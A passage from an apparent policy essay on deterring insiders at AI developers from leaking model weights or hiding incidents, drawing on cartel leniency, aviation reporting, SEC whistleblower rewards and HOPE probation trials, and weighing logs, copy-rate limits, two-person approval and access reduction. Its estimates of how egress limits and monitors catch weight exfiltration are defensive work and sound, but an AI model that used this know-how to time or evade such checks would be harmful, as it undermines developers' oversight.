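The main test of these ideas comes from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. Under a leniency programme, only the first member to confess escapes prosecution, so each has a reason to confess before the others.

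How well a leniency offer works depends on its terms. The United States began offering leniency in 1978 but let prosecutors decide whether to grant it. According to the Department of Justice, that version attracted relatively few applications and exposed no international cartels. In 1993 the department made leniency automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The Kill Switch Act's discount is discretionary, so it looks more like the 1978 version.

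Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, examined 20 years of American cartel cases, covering 207 cartels. Discoveries peaked after the 1993 leniency reform and then fell back. Such a fall can mean that fewer cartels exist. If each cartel has become twice as likely to be discovered and discoveries are no higher than before, there can be only about half as many cartels. Miller concluded that the evidence was consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence, though a before-and-after comparison in one country can't exclude other causes.

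Borrell, García and colleagues (2022), in *Cartel destabilization effect of leniency programs*, used a stronger design, comparing the European Union, which introduced leniency in 1996, with Spain, which waited until 2008. The average duration of discovered cartels roughly doubled in the short run and halved in the long run. Theory predicts this pattern for an effective programme. The least stable cartels collapse at once, leaving mostly long-lasting ones to discover, and leniency later discourages new cartels from forming. Earlier studies had mixed results, and none of this research can observe undiscovered cartels.

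Leniency programmes also depend on a threat of detection from some other source. Applications for leniency fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021 in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, suggests several causes. A company that confesses may still face lawsuits from its victims, and authorities that receive plenty of confessions may put less effort into finding cartels themselves, which makes it safer for companies to stay silent. The decline may not be permanent, since the OECD reports that applications were rising again in many places in 2022.

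An engineer who leaks model weights without help doesn't have to worry that an accomplice will confess first, so leniency should work better on an insider and a buyer, or on several managers who have agreed to hide a containment breach. It could also work on a company that suspects one of its employees is about to report it.

### Reporting honest mistakes in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but their warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA began collecting the reports in 1976.

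NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the FAA waives the fine or suspension, provided that the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. The FAA can still record the violation. NASA has collected well over a million reports, but nobody can say how many accidents they prevented, because aircraft, training and air-traffic control improved over the same period. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a mistake is.

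A similar scheme would suit the technician who forgets to restore a network filter, and other developers would learn about the danger from the reports. The scheme would not protect someone who deliberately copied weights. Aviation's experience also suggests giving the reports to a body that can't punish anyone. The AI Incident Reporting Act would instead send them to the Commerce Department, which would enforce the act.

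### Paying informants

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. In the 2025 financial year it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). One received about $2 million for information that started an investigation into a suspected ongoing fraud. A few large cases can make the total vary widely from year to year. In the previous year it was more than $255 million, including about $98 million shared by two people, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents informants.

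These awards show that informants help win cases, but not that the prospect of a reward brought them forward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales offered better evidence in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, compared with 14% in industries where they usually can't. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

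Rewards also attract useless reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 financial year, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. If each tip took an hour to read, reading all 27,000 would occupy about 13 full-time staff for a year. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people that year.

Trust between colleagues is harder to protect. If any worrying test result could be worth millions to whoever reports it first, researchers may share fewer results, and an informant may wait for a small breach to become a large one. The SEC's rules partly address these problems. The agency can pay more to people who first use their company's internal reporting system. In 2025 it also cut eight awards because the informant had delayed unreasonably, and four because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or profited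 from it.

Experts have disagreed about extending rewards to people who report cartels. In 2011 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, consulted 21 stakeholders. Nine thought rewards could improve detection and deterrence, while 11 thought they could hinder prosecutions. A defence lawyer can, for instance, tell a jury that a witness will be paid if the defendant is convicted. All 16 who took a position on protecting informants from retaliation generally supported it.

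Copying the SEC's formula into AI law would produce odd results. A single $1 million fine under California's SB 53 would earn an informant nothing, because the formula pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million. A $70 million fine under the Kill Switch Act for reporting an incident 35 days late would earn the informant $7 million to $21 million. Exposing a lone engineer who had stolen weights might earn very little, since she could not pay a large fine. A fixed reward from a public fund would fit that case better.

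### Hawaii's experiment with swift punishment

In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, began warning people on probation that every violation, such as a failed drug test or a missed appointment, would bring a prompt but short stay in jail. Under ordinary probation, officers often let violations pass until a judge finally sent the person to prison for years. Alm's programme, known as HOPE, did very well in a one-year randomized trial.

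States copied HOPE before anyone had repeated the trial. By 2015, similar programmes had begun in 28 states, according to the National Institute of Justice. *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) then reported on a larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, which randomly assigned people to HOPE or ordinary probation.

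| | Hawaii | Four other states |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 493 | More than 1,500 |
| New arrests | 21% under HOPE, 47% under ordinary probation | Largely similar in both groups |
| Prison and jail | Sentences of 138 days under HOPE, 267 days under ordinary probation | Courts revoked probation more often under HOPE at two sites |

The information about Hawaii comes from the National Institute of Justice. In the larger trial, the extra drug tests and the cost of serving warrants also made savings doubtful. Lattimore and colleagues concluded that HOPE was unlikely to offer better results at lower cost for most moderate- and high-risk probationers. The program tested in a separate Delaware trial also failed to reduce reoffending.

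Hawaii's ordinary probation may have been unusually lax, leaving HOPE more to improve, or Alm's personal commitment may have mattered. Neither trial isolated the effect of speed, because HOPE changed the speed and certainty of punishment and the warnings together. The larger trial still weakens the case that quick, modest sanctions will reduce offending wherever courts adopt them.

It is less informative about engineers, who don't usually break rules because of an addiction. A developer could still try the method on frequent minor violations, such as password sharing, by suspending the employee's access for a day each time. The method would be of little use against the theft of weights, because an employee may steal them once, without committing a smaller violation first. The revocations are also a warning that closer checking can uncover more violations and lead to more punishment without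 improving behaviour.

### Logs, second signatures and quick removal of access

A developer can log every attempt to open or copy its weights and store the log where the people it covers can't edit it. Identifying a leaker from the log is difficult because leakers are so rare. Suppose 1,000 employees have access, one of them leaks each year, and the software that checks the log flags 1% of innocent employees each month. Even if it always catches the leaker, it raises about 120 false alarms for each real one.

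Each false alarm may lead an investigator to read an innocent person's messages. Monitoring records could also expose a safety researcher who saved a worrying test report to show a regulator. A developer can limit both problems by monitoring model weights closely and ordinary documents lightly, and by requiring independent approval before anyone searches a named employee's records.

Slowing down copying gives monitors more time to notice it. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights and requires two people to authorize access to them. If the limit were one gigabyte an hour, copying 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take about 42 days. If monitors had an independent 10% chance of noticing each day, they would have about a 99% chance of noticing before the copy was complete.

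Two-person approval forces a would-be leaker to recruit or deceive a colleague. The National Security Agency adopted such a rule for its system administrators after Edward Snowden's leaks. The rule fails if the second person approves everything without checking, which becomes more likely as requests multiply. It also slows research. If 40 researchers each make five requests a day and wait ten minutes for each, together they lose about 33 hours of work a day. Developers can reduce the delay by letting researchers run experiments on secure machines that don't allow copying, and requiring a second person's approval only to move the model file.

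A developer can remove someone's access within minutes of a serious alarm or a resignation, and can restore it if the alarm proves false. Immediate dismissal is riskier because a mistake is harder to undo and may create a grievance. The developer can instead suspend the person's access, keep them on full pay during the investigation, and decide about the job after a hearing. This provides most of the security benefit without punishing an innocent person. Research on company security rules finds only a weak link between the speed of punishment and compliance, so there is little reason to hurry the punishment itself.

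### Fewer people with access

Even a strong deterrent leaves some risk with every person who can copy the weights. If n people have access and each has a probability q of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The inputs below are illustrative because nobody knows the real probability for an AI engineer. The formula also assumes that each person's decision to leak is independent of anyone else's.

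| People with access | Each person's yearly chance of leaking | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 2.5% |

The second row applies the 20% fall in arrests under California's three-strikes law. A penalty that halved every person's chance of leaking would be impressively effective, but it would still leave a 39% chance of a leak. Limiting access to 50 people lowers the risk to 5%. A penalty alone would have to stop about 95% of the people who would otherwise have leaked to achieve the same result.

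A scandal or a round of layoffs could anger many employees at once, so their decisions to leak are not fully independent. Suppose each person's yearly chance of leaking is 0.05% in nine years out of ten and 0.55% in the tenth, for the same average of 0.1%. The average yearly chance of a leak is then about 45% with 1,000 people and still about 5% with 50. A more serious problem is that the 50 who keep access may be the people foreign recruiters most want to reach. If each had a 0.5% chance of leaking, the overall risk would be 22%, still well below the 39% that would result from halving everyone's chance.

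The National Security Agency also took this approach after Snowden's leaks. In August 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, said it would cut its system administrators by about 90% and automate much of their work. An AI developer may find such a cut harder, because some research requires direct work on the weights. Such a cut also doesn't prevent an unsanctioned deployment, since the executives who order a launch don't need to copy anything.

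A developer can keep a model's weights on a few guarded machines and still let hundreds of staff read the safety test reports. If only 50 people could see those reports, far fewer employees would be able to warn a regulator about a bad result.
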